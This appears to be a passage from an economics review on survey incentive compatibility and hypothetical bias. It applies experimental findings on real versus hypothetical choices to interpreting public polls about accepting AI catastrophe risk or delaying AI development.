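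When a question offers three or more policies, a respondent may do better by not choosing her favorite. Quinnipiac's respondents could say that AI companies should stop, slow down or take another course. Suppose companies would do whatever the largest group chose. Someone who wants them to stop, but thinks the real contest is between slowing down and carrying on, should choose slowing down. The 30% who chose a stop would then be fewer than the people who wanted one. She should still answer truthfully if she has no idea how others will vote, since no option then looks like a wasted vote, or if the authority will provide every option except one, as when it has to close one of five fishing lakes.

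Open-ended questions, which ask for the most a respondent would pay, can give her reason to answer untruthfully. If she values the wetland at $15 and expects a bill of $20, she should say zero, because any positive amount makes the programme look more worthwhile. If she values it at $30, her best answer depends on how she thinks the government will use it. She should name a huge figure if officials will simply add up the answers, but only about $20 if a higher figure might raise her own share of the bill. Early open-ended surveys produced a great many zeros, though many economists had expected enormous amounts. A zero may come from someone who does not care about the wetland or from someone who would pay $15.

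Some surveys print a range of amounts on a payment card and ask the respondent to pick one. Carson and Groves suspect that the card makes people less sure of the actual cost, which would raise understated answers towards people's real limits, though some people might then answer above their limit. People may also treat the printed amounts as clues. Many respondents would take a card of AI risks running from 0.01% to 10% to mean that a sensible answer lies in the middle.

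Asking a second yes-or-no question at a new price gives more information, but it also changes the offer. Someone who refuses $20 and then hears $10 may hold out for $5. Someone who accepts $20 and then hears $40 may refuse, even if the programme is worth $50 to her, because the government was apparently ready to provide it for $20. A survey that asked the same people about a ten-year delay and then a fifty-year delay would have this problem, because respondents willing to wait fifty years have little reason to say so once they know that ten years is on offer.

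### Extra conditions for a series of votes

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers ask each person to choose repeatedly between programmes that differ in cost and other features. They then estimate the value of each feature from the answers. A survey on AI might vary the length of a delay, the remaining risk of catastrophe and the tax that pays for enforcement.

Vossler and colleagues work out when a series of yes-or-no votes remains truthful. Respondents must still care about the outcome, payment must still be compulsory and more yes votes must still make adoption more likely. In place of the requirement for a single vote, they need three others:

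- The authority will adopt at most one policy.
- Each vote affects the chance of only one policy, and the chance of each policy depends on only one vote.
- Each proposal in the survey matches exactly one policy that the authority might adopt, with the same features and the same cost.

If two policies could go ahead together, the value of one might depend on the other, for instance because the respondent could afford only one of them. Requiring each vote to affect only one policy keeps her from trading one vote off against another. Under all these conditions, the effect of changing several votes is the sum of separate terms, each equal to her influence on one policy times her stake in it, so she can treat each question as if it were the only one.

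Experimenters can give respondents a reason to answer truthfully. Vossler and colleagues had volunteers in Quebec vote on 12 tree-planting projects, each at a stated cost. In one version, they rolled a 12-sided die to select a project, then carried it out with a probability equal to the share of the group that had voted yes on it. In a group of 30, one yes vote would raise that project's chance of being carried out by 1/12 × 1/30, or 1 in 360, without changing the chance of any other project.

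A survey about national policy cannot easily convince respondents that one question will be picked at random and the other answers thrown away. Everyone in a city breathes the same air, so if officials ask about six levels of pollution, respondents know that the officials will eventually have to choose one level for the whole city. Few would believe that the choice will depend on only one randomly picked question.

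Suppose a survey offers a five-year delay in AI that cuts the risk of catastrophe to 2%, and later a ten-year delay that cuts it to 0.5%. A respondent prefers ten years to five and five years to none. If she suspects that the government will choose the shortest delay with majority support, she should vote against the five-year delay so that it isn't chosen over the ten-year one. A researcher who took her vote at face value would wrongly conclude that cutting the risk to 2% was not worth a five-year delay to her.

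### The highest risk you would accept

The most natural question about AI risk is open-ended: what is the highest chance of catastrophe you would accept in return for the benefits? Suppose an authority asks ten people this question. It thinks the true risk is 3% and will go ahead if the average answer is above 3%.

Nine people give answers that average 3.2%, for a total of 28.8. The tenth would accept no more than 2%, so she wants the authority to stop. If she answers 2%, the total is 30.8, the average is 3.08% and the authority goes ahead. If she answers zero, the average is 2.88% and it stops. Any answer up to 1.2% would also stop it.

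Someone who wants the AI is also tempted to exaggerate. If nine others average 2.7% and his limit is 5%, an honest answer brings the average to 2.93% and the authority stops. If he answers 6%, the average rises to 3.03% and the authority goes ahead.

When everyone reasons like this, cautious people answer zero and eager people answer 100%. If one person in ten answers 100% and the rest answer zero, the average is 10%, so one enthusiast outweighs nine people who want to stop. He could outweigh as many as 32, because they cannot answer below zero to offset him. The published average would then match nobody's actual limit.

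The cautious respondent has reason to exaggerate her caution if she believes that a lower average answer makes the authority more likely to stop, even if she does not know the other answers. She has less reason to do so if she does not know the authority's own estimate of the risk, because the estimate might turn out to be 1%, which she would accept, and her answer of zero could then block an AI she wants.

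The authority could remove the temptation to exaggerate by counting answers instead of averaging them, and going ahead only if more than half are above 3%. An answer of 0% would then have the same effect as an honest 2%, and an answer of 100% the same effect as an honest 5%. But this is a yes-or-no vote on a 3% risk, so a person whose limit is 2% has no particular reason to say 2% instead of 1%. To give her one, the authority would have to keep its estimate secret, or draw the threshold at random, and promise to use the answers only for the count. Carson, Groves and Machina think such a promise cannot work in surveys, because an agency that has people's exact limits cannot credibly commit to ignoring them.

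### When voicing a view outweighs the result

The theory so far assumes that respondents care only about what happens after the survey. They may also enjoy saying what they believe, or want to think of themselves as responsible. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021), a review, describes a theory by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter that people overstate their willingness to pay for morally good causes partly because doing so helps them see themselves as good. Expressing support for preventing an AI catastrophe could easily serve the same purpose.

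An expressive motive can be added to the formula as an amount e, the money value of the satisfaction a respondent gets from saying yes. She votes yes if

influence × stake + e > 0.

Suppose a delay in AI would leave her $2,000 worse off overall, and her influence is one in 100,000. Voting yes then has an expected cost of 2 cents ($2,000 ÷ 100,000). If supporting caution gives her 5 cents' worth of satisfaction, she comes out 3 cents ahead by voting for a delay she does not want. Without this expressive motive she would vote no at any positive influence, but with it she votes no only if her influence is greater than one in 40,000, where the expected cost of voting yes is exactly 5 cents.

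The respondent's best answer now depends on how large her influence is, not only on whether it is zero. Chen and Schonger reach the same conclusion about moral decisions in general. People who care only about consequences or only about duty make the same choice however likely it is to take effect, but people with both motives may change their choice as that probability changes.

The stakes in an AI catastrophe are much larger than $2,000. The Australian delay question offered a cut in risk of 4.5 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill the respondent, and she values her life at the usual $10 million, that cut is worth 0.045 × $10 million, or $450,000, to her. At an influence of one in 100,000, a yes is worth $4.50 before subtracting the cost of the delay, which is 90 times the expressive motive.

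| Influence | Value of a $2,000 stake | Value of a $450,000 stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 | $450 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 cents | $4.50 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 cents | 4.5 cents |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The cost of the delay could cancel most of this. If losing ten years of new medicines and higher income is as bad for her as losing $440,000, her net stake is $10,000 and a yes vote is worth 10 cents to her, still more than the expressive motive. If the loss is equivalent to $452,000, the delay leaves her $2,000 worse off, but she votes for it anyway, as before. With e at 5 cents and influence at one in 100,000, the expressive motive can change the votes only of people whom the delay would make less than $5,000 worse off. At one in 10 million, that limit rises to $500,000, and the motive could decide almost anyone's vote.

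The $4.50 depends on several assumptions. The value falls to 45 cents if the catastrophe would kill only one person in ten, or if she thinks the risk and the reduction are both a tenth of what the question states. It falls to zero if she believes that nobody will act on the survey. The calculation also extrapolates from a value that economists derive from very small risks, and it treats a death decades away as a death now.

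On the other hand, it counts only her own life. Suppose she values the delay's benefit to each of 20 million fellow citizens at just $1. That adds $20 million to her stake, or $200 when multiplied by an influence of one in 100,000. A respondent who cares even slightly about strangers therefore has a far stronger reason to vote for the policy she thinks best than one who counts only herself. It is doubtful that people think about surveys this way, but a tiny influence does not by itself make an answer about extinction frivolous.

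A small influence also gives people little reason to think hard. Someone with 2 cents at stake will not spend ten minutes comparing a delay with the treatments she might miss, even if she has no wish to mislead anyone. Carson, Groves and their co-authors allow for this in their 2004 paper, sketching a version in which random errors become more common as the vote becomes less likely to bind, because people put less effort into deciding. Such errors would not necessarily push the yes-share up or down, but careless respondents may be especially likely to overlook a drawback that the question mentions only briefly or leaves them to imagine.

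An expressive motive can also decide how people vote in a real national referendum, where a voter may have less influence than one in 100,000. If the motive affects survey answers and votes in the same way, it causes no hypothetical bias.

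## Experiments comparing hypothetical choices with paid ones

Economists first compared hypothetical answers with paid ones in Stockholm. Bohm (1972), in *Estimating the demand for public goods*, asked several groups how much it was worth to them to see a television programme on closed-circuit television before it was broadcast. For five of the groups the offer was real, and the organisers would show the programme if the stated amounts covered its cost. Each of these groups had its own rule for what people then paid, ranging from the full amount they had stated to nothing.

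Some of these rules rewarded people for naming too little, and others for naming too much. The five averages all fell between about 7 and 9 kronor, although strategic answers should have put them far apart. Bohm concluded that economists might have exaggerated the danger of such answers. Another group answered a hypothetical question and averaged about 10 kronor, roughly 15% to 40% more than the paying groups. Many later experiments found much larger gaps between hypothetical and paid answers.

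### Votes with and without a bill

In 1995 Ronald Cummings, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström tested yes-or-no questions, the format the NOAA panel had recommended two years earlier. They offered people everyday products at a stated price, including an electric juicer offered to members of a church group. Some people only had to say whether they would buy, while others had to pay if they said yes. More people said yes when they didn't have to pay. The paid answers are a sound benchmark, because a buyer gets the product only by saying yes and paying for it. But the panel had recommended votes on public goods, and these products were private goods.

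Cummings, Elliott and colleagues (1997), in *Are Hypothetical Referenda Incentive Compatible?*, compared real votes with hypothetical ones. Some groups voted on whether everyone in the room would give $10 to an environmental organisation in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The organisation would use the money to print and distribute a guide for low-income Hispanic households living above an aquifer that might be contaminated. The guide explained which wells were at risk and how to get the water tested for free. If more than half the group voted yes, everybody paid, including those who had voted no. The researchers asked other groups to suppose that the same proposal was real and vote on it. The yes-share was 18.2 percentage points higher in the hypothetical votes.

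In *Incentive Compatible Referenda and the Valuation of Environmental Goods*, Taylor suggested that free-riding might also explain part of the gap between hypothetical and real votes. Someone who wanted the households to have the guide might still vote no in a real vote, hoping that donors outside the room would pay, which would make the real yes-share too low. By the time of Taylor's experiments, the organisation had ended the programme, leaving several hundred households without a guide. It agreed to distribute exactly as many more guides as each group paid for, at $5 a copy, so nobody else could fund them.

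In Taylor's experiment, 58.4% of 77 students voted yes when the vote was hypothetical, and 40.5% of 79 did when it was real. This gap of 17.9 points is almost the same as in the earlier experiment, so free-riding probably explains little of it. Because the samples were small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 points. But another experiment with the original design found a gap of 16.7 points, which makes one near the bottom of that range unlikely.

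The overstatement occurred even though the researchers had asked people casting hypothetical votes to answer as if they were paying cash. Carson and Groves would call this result irrelevant because the voters knew they had no influence, and this objection has led other researchers to vary the chance that a vote is binding. The experiments are still a fair model of most AI polls, because respondents to those polls have little sign that anyone will act on the result.

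### Selling a hunting permit

Accepting a risk in return for a benefit is closer to selling than to buying. In the best-known early experiment on selling, *Measuring Values of Extramarket Goods*, Bishop and Heberlein (1979) drew random samples of hunters who held permits to shoot one goose in part of Wisconsin in early October 1978. They posted 237 hunters a cheque for between $1 and $200, with instructions to return either the cheque or the permit. Another 353 hunters received a questionnaire with hypothetical questions about selling or buying a permit. The cash offers implied an average permit value of $63, and the hypothetical offers to sell implied $101.

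The questionnaire also asked what hunters would pay for a permit, and those answers implied only $21. Bishop and Heberlein concluded that hypothetical selling prices are too high and hypothetical buying prices too low. Their data support only the claim about selling prices, because no hunter in the experiment bought a permit with cash. People often want more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so the $21 figure might have been accurate.

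Economists came to believe that hypothetical bias was worse for selling than for buying, partly because of a 2001 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by John List and Craig Gallet. Murphy, Allen and colleagues checked that result in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* and found that it was based on eight selling observations. Two of these came from one 1987 study and had ratios of hypothetical to real value at least 17 times the average of the rest. That study used an open question for the hypothetical values and a special auction for the real ones, so the difference in method may have caused much of the gap.

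*The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu 2021) later pooled 86 results from 21 studies of selling. Most showed no bias, or less than is usual for buying. In the paper's own field experiment, people asked roughly the same price for a container of honey whether the sale was hypothetical or real. These findings weaken the case for the NOAA panel's advice to avoid compensation questions. However, people know roughly what honey costs, but have no such guide when asked what payment they would accept for a small increase in their risk of death.

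### The average gap and the typical gap

The pooled estimates for buying differ a good deal, mainly because researchers included different experiments and summarised them differently. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) has the largest collection of experiments. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses the earlier collections together with newer studies. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) covers only things people buy in shops.

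| Meta-analysis | Studies | Ratio of hypothetical to real value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | Mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu on buying | 131 | Mean about 2 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | About 1.2 |

The common claim that people overstate their willingness to pay two- or threefold is based on mean ratios of hypothetical to actual payments. The median ratio is much lower. In the 83 comparisons that Murphy and colleagues pooled, the ten largest ratios average 10.3, with a maximum of 25, and the other 73 average 1.54. Half of the ratios lie between 0.85 and 1.50.

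Averaging ratios adds to the difference. If people in one experiment state four times what they pay, and people in another state a quarter of what they pay, the errors are proportionally equal and opposite, but the mean of the two ratios, 4 and 0.25, is about 2.1. Because a ratio has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero, overstatement can raise the mean more than understatement can lower it.

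The median is the better guess for a typical experiment but a poor guide to the worst case. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern explaining which experiments produced the very large gaps, and they warned against dismissing those gaps as flukes. Knowing that a ratio of 1.4 is more common than 10 is of limited help to a designer who cannot tell in advance which one a survey will have. The pooled figures also include surveys in which researchers had tried to reduce the bias. Excluding those surveys raises the median in the collection by Atozou and colleagues from 1.41 to 1.58 and the mean from 2.11 to 2.52.

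Researchers disagree about what makes the gap larger:

- **The amount.** In the regression by Murphy and colleagues, a stated value of $10 goes with almost no bias, $21.50 with a ratio of 1.5 and $32.50 with a ratio of 2. Part of this is probably mechanical, since any experiment in which people happen to state too much will have both a high stated value and a high ratio.
- **The format.** Asking people to choose between options goes with smaller gaps than asking them to name a figure. Penn and Hu also found smaller gaps in choice experiments, but auctions did little better than referendum votes.
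- **The good.** List and Gallet found larger gaps for public goods than for private ones, and so did Penn and Hu. Another team found the reverse. The medians in the collection by Atozou and colleagues are nearly identical, at 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private goods.
- **The people.** Murphy and colleagues found larger gaps among students, though nearly all the students took part in group sessions, so the setting could be the cause. Penn and Hu found students no less reliable than anyone else.

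Murphy and colleagues needed values in dollars, so their collection excludes votes like the one on the water guide. They left out 13 studies that reported only the share of people saying yes. Their ratio of 1.35 therefore cannot be used to correct the share of people who say yes to an AI delay.

The paid choices in these experiments are also an imperfect measure of real behavior. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) quotes Wuyang Hu as saying he takes the "real" spending figures "with a grain of salt". Participants may know that someone is watching, and a room set up as a shop differs from a real shop. If people spend or give more when watched, the true gap between hypothetical and real choices is larger than the measured one.

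### Trade-offs hold up better than totals

Most of the experiments above ask about one good at one price, whereas choice experiments vary several features at once. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 choice experiments that included a more realistic choice as a benchmark, and the results depended strongly on the field. Among the 18 studies of consumer goods, 11 found strong evidence of bias, and 12 of the 14 transport studies found it. Seven of the ten health studies found little or none, and the 15 environmental studies were mixed.

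The health results look encouraging, because nine of the ten studies compared survey answers with what patients, doctors or health authorities actually did. One study asked doctors which drugs for alcoholism they would prescribe and compared the answers with their prescriptions. But each of the ten studies surveyed the same people it observed. In environmental experiments, Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found less bias when the same people made both choices than when separate groups did, perhaps because people like to appear consistent. Doctors also know the drugs from practice, but nobody has experience of weighing utopia against extinction.

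In several consumer studies, people overstated how likely they were to buy but accurately valued one feature relative to another. Shoppers choosing hypothetically between steaks were too likely to say they would buy one, but their answers gave roughly the right premium for a better cut. In an experiment on donations to restore land after wildfires, three times as many people chose to give when the choice was hypothetical as when it involved real money. These results suggest that a survey could be better at measuring how many extra years of delay people would accept for a given cut in risk than whether they want a delay at all.

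Hypothetical bias may be larger when the good has a moral side. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter compared real and hypothetical choices about giving to a wildlife campaign and about an ordinary voucher, and found significant bias in the value people put on the campaign but none for the voucher. Preventing a catastrophe is more like the campaign than the voucher.

Hypothetical bias can also distort comparisons between versions of a question. Suppose 80% of poll respondents support a ten-year delay and 60% support a fifty-year delay, but in a real vote the figures might be 60% and 20%. The longer delay would then reduce support by 40 points, not 20 as in the poll. An experiment on the ten-year delay alone would detect the 20-point bias in support for that delay, but not the error in the comparison. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes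 and treatment effects*, makes the general argument and reanalyses three experiments that varied both the stakes and something else. In some cases hypothetical stakes raised the average answer but reduced the effect of the treatment, or the other way round.

### Choices about danger and harm

Few experiments on consumer goods involve anything frightening. Charles Holt and Susan Laury came closer in 2002 by offering people real and hypothetical gambles with large prizes. Each person chose ten times between a safe lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, paying $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher prize in both lotteries rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one.

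Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times the original stakes, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. When the prizes were hypothetical, people made about five safe choices however large the stakes. With real money, the average rose to about seven at the highest stakes. Someone who makes five safe choices switches to the risky lottery when the chance of its bad result falls to 40%, while someone who makes seven waits until it falls to 20%. By this measure, people at the highest stakes accepted about twice as much risk when the money was hypothetical.

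Glenn Harrison and others objected that every participant had faced the small stakes first, which might have exaggerated the response to the large ones. Holt and Laury repeated the experiment without that order and again found that large real stakes made people more cautious, while large hypothetical stakes did not. Their lotteries still differ from an AI gamble in two ways. The worst result was a small gain, and the chances were easy to grasp, such as 30% or 40%, whereas the SARA gamble has a 1% chance of disaster.

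People also underestimate how much they will pay to escape something unpleasant. Kang and Camerer asked volunteers how much they would pay to avoid eating food they disliked, and Haghani and colleagues report that the volunteers paid more when they really faced the food than they offered hypothetically. Many transport studies show a similar pattern. Drivers in an American road-pricing project valued time saved in traffic more highly when they paid real tolls than when they answered a survey. In a laboratory experiment, people valued avoiding unexpected waits only 70% as much in hypothetical choices as in real ones. One explanation is the hot-cold empathy gap, in which a calm person has trouble imagining how strongly she will feel when she is frightened, hungry or stuck.

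FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) gave people hypothetical and real choices to keep money at the cost of an electric shock to another person. People kept more of the money when the shocks were real, though giving them more detail about the situation narrowed the difference. But Teper and colleagues found that people cheated less on a real maths test than they had predicted, so people do not always overestimate how well they will behave.

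In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues tested a version of the trolley problem, a puzzle about harming one to save several. Participants could let five mice receive a painful shock or press a button to shock one other mouse instead. People who stood before the cages were more likely to press the button than people who only imagined the choice. About a sixth of the first group did nothing, while about a third of the second group said they would do nothing. No mouse received a shock.

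Bishop and Heberlein cite an older comparison, which involved no money, as a warning to economists. In the early 1930s La Piere wrote to 251 American restaurants, hotels and other businesses asking whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 91% said no and one said yes. Chinese guests had already visited all 251, and only one had turned them away. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the door, so this is weak evidence that any individual acted inconsistently. Still, it is easier to refuse in principle than to refuse somebody who has arrived. Respondents who reject a 1% risk of catastrophe in a questionnaire might likewise find it harder to turn down twenty more years of life if someone actually offered them.

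### Which way the error runs for accepted AI risk

A simple formula shows why evidence on willingness to pay cannot settle the direction. Suppose advanced AI would bring a respondent benefits worth B, unless a catastrophe happens, which would cost her L. If the chance of catastrophe is p, she breaks even when p × L = (1 − p) × B, so the highest risk she should accept is

p = B ÷ (B + L).

Suppose the catastrophe would be 49 times as bad for her as the benefits would be good. Her true limit is then a 1 in 50, or 2%, risk of catastrophe. The table shows the limit she would state if she misjudged the catastrophe or the benefits because the choice was hypothetical.

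| Distortion | B | L | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Catastrophe seems twice as bad | 1 | 98 | 1% |
| Catastrophe seems half as bad | 1 | 24.5 | 3.9% |
| Benefits seem twice as good | 2 | 49 | 3.9% |
| Both seem twice as strong | 2 | 98 | 2% |

Willingness-to-pay experiments measure how much people overstate the value of a good in money, which they handle every day. In the AI gamble, nobody has experienced either the benefit or the harm. If people exaggerate the value of an extra twenty years of life as much as they exaggerate the harm of extinction, the highest risk they say they would accept could be exactly right. The error depends on which side they exaggerate more, and we can't infer that from a ratio of 1.35 or 2.60 for clean rivers and groceries.

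The experiments on selling and on gambling found opposite biases. The goose hunters demanded 1.6 times as much compensation in hypothetical sales as in real ones, as if they had overrated what they were giving up. A survey on AI risk usually fixes the benefit, so a respondent with the same bias would understate the risk she would accept, and a true limit of 2% would become about 1.25%. Holt and Laury's participants accepted about twice as much risk in hypothetical gambles, as if a bad result seemed less bad when imagined. That bias alone would turn 2% into 4%. If both biases applied in full, the stated limit would be 2.5%, and if Penn and Hu are right that compensation questions have little bias, it would be closer to 4%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether either bias applies to small chances of death.

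Half of the SARA sample refused a 1% risk. Some of them would accept it in a real choice if people overstate their caution in surveys, as the hunters did, more than they overstate their boldness. If the reverse is true, some of those who accepted the risk would back out. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people protect others more in hypothetical choices than in real ones. This is another reason to think the survey answers are too cautious, since accepting the gamble exposes strangers and children to danger for a reward.

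Questions about paying for safety are more like the usual experiments, and people probably answer them more generously than they would if they had to pay. An 18-point gap like the one for the water guide would cut the Australians' support for a ten-year delay from 80% to 62%. In Politico's poll, it would cut the share of Americans who said developers should pause from 48% to 30%, slightly below the 31% who wanted them to continue. These adjusted figures are only illustrative, because the gap came from a $10 payment for a leaflet and could be larger or smaller for other costs.

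People may also overstate their support for a long delay because they underestimate the burden of waiting when they only imagine it, as they did in the transport experiments. Experiments on money have mostly found that people are about as impatient in hypothetical choices as in real ones, according to Haghani and colleagues. But smokers were more impatient when the cigarettes were real, and patients waiting for a treatment may be more like those smokers than like students waiting for a few dollars. A ten-year delay would also need support year after year, and in one study of consumer choices, survey answers predicted the market well at first but less well as time passed.

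Kang and Camerer's experiment is evidence in the opposite direction. Their volunteers offered too little to avoid something unpleasant until it was in front of them, and paying for AI safety is also paying to avoid something dreadful. If AI began to look dangerous in daily life, people might back a longer delay than they do now in surveys. Part of that difference would come from changed circumstances, not survey error, because voters would know something about the risk that today's respondents do not.

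Careless answers also bias the results. Fitzgerald describes a review of 31 studies in which answers almost always became less scattered once real money was at stake. Scatter pulls a yes-share towards 50%. If a fifth of the Australians had answered at random, the 80% in favor of a delay would mean that 87.5% of the others supported it. On a question about the highest acceptable risk, scatter raises the average, because a person whose limit is 0.1% has almost no room to err downwards. If one respondent in a hundred carelessly typed 50%, the average would rise by half a percentage point, a large error when many people's limits are around 1%, while the median would barely change.

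## Experiments that vary whether respondents think their answers count

Most of the experiments described so far compare a choice that certainly takes effect with one that certainly does not. A survey for a government falls in between, because officials may act on it or ignore it. Economists have studied these uncertain cases in two ways. Some hold real votes and tell people the chance that the result will take effect. Others survey people about a real policy and ask how much influence they think the survey has.

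In the votes, the experimenter randomly assigns the chance that a vote counts, so any large difference between groups probably comes from that chance. But experimenters can only do this with goods they can deliver for a few dollars per person. Surveys can cover any policy, but respondents already have their own beliefs about whether the survey matters, and those who think it does may differ in other ways from those who don't.

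### Votes with a stated chance of taking effect

Carson and colleagues recruited visitors to a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, in April 2001. Each group voted on whether everyone present would pay $10 for a ticket stub from the 1996 baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. set the world record for most consecutive games played. If more than half voted yes, everyone paid and got a stub. One of the researchers had collected the stubs at the ballpark, and only one of more than 400 participants had ever seen one, so people had little hope of getting one elsewhere.

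In some groups, the organiser rolled a ten-sided die after a winning vote to decide whether it took effect. In the groups with a 20% chance, for example, people paid and got their stubs only if the die came up 1 or 2. *Using Ex Ante Approaches to Obtain Credible Signals for Value* (Landry and List, 2007) used the same design with football ticket stubs and a coin flip. Both experiments also included votes that the organisers described as purely hypothetical. The table shows the share who voted yes.

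| Chance that a winning vote takes effect | Baseball stub, $10 | Football stub, $5 | Football stub, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45.8% | 33% | 19% |
| 80% | 41.3% | – | – |
| 50% | 48.1% | 32% | 20% |
| 20% | 44.0% | – | – |
| 0% (hypothetical) | 60.3% | 84% | 75% |

The share of respondents who said yes was about the same when their answers had any real chance of counting as when they were certain to count, and much higher when they had no chance. The theory implies this knife-edge result. Carson and colleagues saw it as support for Carson and Groves's objection to purely hypothetical experiments.

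The flat part of the pattern is uncertain. In the baseball vote, the estimated change in the yes-share between a 20% chance and certainty is zero, but the margin of error is about 16 points either way, as large as the jump at 0%. The football votes make a big shift less likely, though they tested only a 50% chance. Wording may also explain part of the jump, because the organisers described the hypothetical votes differently as well as removing the stakes.

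Hypothetical voters were also less sensitive to price. When the football stub cost $10 instead of $5, the share voting yes fell by more than two-fifths in the binding votes but only by about a tenth in the hypothetical ones. If the same happens in AI surveys, respondents will seem nearly as willing to accept a long delay as a short one.

Carson and colleagues also tested whether people answer untruthfully when they have a reason to. In some groups, a winning vote guaranteed the stubs and the die decided only whether people had to pay for them. The share voting yes was 71.4% when the chance of paying was 20% (an expected price of $2) and 58.2% when it was 80% (an expected price of $8). Many of the yes voters would presumably have voted no if they were certain to pay $10, so their votes did not show whether the stub was worth $10 to them.

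Carson and colleagues use this result to explain an earlier one that seems to contradict the theory. In 1998 Cummings and Taylor asked groups in Atlanta to vote on paying for the water-safety guides in New Mexico, and found that the share voting yes varied with the chance that the vote would be binding. The pattern closely resembled the one in the groups that might get their stubs free. Carson and colleagues suggest that the Atlanta voters thought the guides might reach the households some other way, perhaps through a fundraising drive that a strong yes vote would encourage. That is plausible, but almost any result that contradicts the theory could be explained by what voters may have been thinking.

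### Smaller and vaguer influence

Even the 20% chance gave people far more influence than a national survey does. Suppose the stub is worth $6 to a participant, so buying it for $10 would leave her $4 worse off. If she has one chance in ten of casting the deciding vote, and the vote has a 20% chance of being binding, voting yes costs her an average of 8 cents (0.1 × 0.2 × $4), which is enough to outweigh an expressive motive worth 5 cents. If she had only a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the average cost would be too small to outweigh that motive. Answers could therefore hold steady from 100% down to 20% and still change at the levels of influence that surveys offer.

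A ticket stub is also a poor test of such motives because people feel no duty to want one. Chen and Schonger propose detecting a sense of duty by varying the chance that a decision has consequences, but this requires a decision that people care about morally.

Vossler and Evans (2009), in *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab*, used a good with more moral appeal and, for some respondents, left vague how much their votes would count. Students voted on whether everyone in their group would pay between $1 and $8 for a classroom recycling container. Some cast votes that were binding by majority rule. Others were told only that the organisers would treat the votes as advice and that more yes votes would make the container more likely, and a third set cast hypothetical votes. According to a review by Poe and Vossler (2009), *Consequentiality and contingent values*, the hypothetical votes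 implied about twice the willingness to pay of the binding ones, while the advisory votes did not differ detectably from the binding ones.

Of these experiments, the advisory vote most resembles a government survey, and its result is encouraging for contingent valuation. But the students could see the people who would make the decision and collect the money. Someone answering an online poll about AI has no such contact with whoever might impose a delay.

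All these comparisons rely on people voting truthfully when the vote is binding. Poe and Vossler tested that assumption with four experiments in which the researchers set the good's value. For example, a participant might receive $8 and pay $5 if the vote passed, so she would gain $3 from a yes result. Of the 603 votes, 556 (92%) matched the voter's financial interest. Most mistakes involved small sums, though some students in Northern Ireland voted against their interest with $2 at stake, and Poe and Vossler could not explain why.

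### The tree-planting votes

The Quebec tree-planting experiment combined real votes with a question about influence. Its 220 volunteers faced costs of C$10 to C$75 per project. A die selected the project for one group. For a second group, the organisers drew a poker chip from a bag containing one chip for each vote. A third group knew only that its votes would help determine which project, if any, went ahead. Members of these three groups had to pay if a project went ahead. A fourth group never had to pay. The organisers told everyone that a government agency would see the results.

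Vossler and colleagues estimate that people in the die-roll group were willing to pay an average of C$45.05 for 600 metres of roadside planted with three rows of trees. The estimate for the group that never had to pay was 32% higher, at C$59.63. Average willingness to pay did not differ detectably among the three paying groups. But the group without a stated rule gave answers that were 50% more scattered than the die-roll group's, and a quarter of the people in it said they had considered how others might vote. The lack of decision rules in AI polls may therefore scatter answers more than it shifts them in one direction.

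After the votes, Vossler and colleagues asked how far people thought their choices would be "taken into account by public authorities". Of the 55 people who never had to pay, one answered "not at all", 24 answered "very weakly" or "weakly", and 30 answered "moderately" or higher. People who expected their choices to have more influence stated lower values. An extra 100 metres of trees was worth an estimated C$9.70 to someone who answered "very weakly" and C$5.50 to someone who answered "moderately", compared with C$3.90 in the die-roll group. When Vossler and colleagues left out the 25 people who answered "weakly" or lower, the remaining answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of the paying groups.

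This is a gradual change. All but one of the 25 people left out thought they had at least a little influence, which should have been enough according to the theory. Perhaps people need to feel they have more than a little influence before they take a cost seriously. Or some of those who answered "weakly" may have meant "not at all" and been too polite to say so. It's also harder to detect a difference with only 30 people left.

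Vossler and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to hotly debated topics, where people have fixed political views or distrust policymakers' aims. More respondents may vote strategically there. AI regulation is increasingly such a topic.

### Surveys that ask whether the survey matters

Herriges, Kling and colleagues (2010), in *What are the consequences of consequentiality?*, studied a survey on improving water quality in Iowa lakes. Respondents rated the survey's likely effect on lake policy from 1 (no effect) to 5 (definite effect). Fewer than 7% chose 1. Willingness to pay had the same distribution across ratings 2 to 5, but a different one among respondents who chose 1.

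That 7% is probably lower than most surveys would find. Poe and Vossler note that similar surveys in Iowa had affected policy, and they expect many more people to think their answers have no influence when a survey looks purely academic. It is also hard to say much about such a small group.

Mohr, Groothuis and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring consequentiality*, surveyed 737 people in the Appalachian region of the eastern United States. Respondents voted on plans to cut road salt in local streams by 10%, 25% or 50%, each of which would require a one-time tax. They also said how far they agreed that the survey could affect their county's decisions. Mohr and colleagues classed people who disagreed as seeing the survey as inconsequential, and tried three stricter definitions that added other questions.

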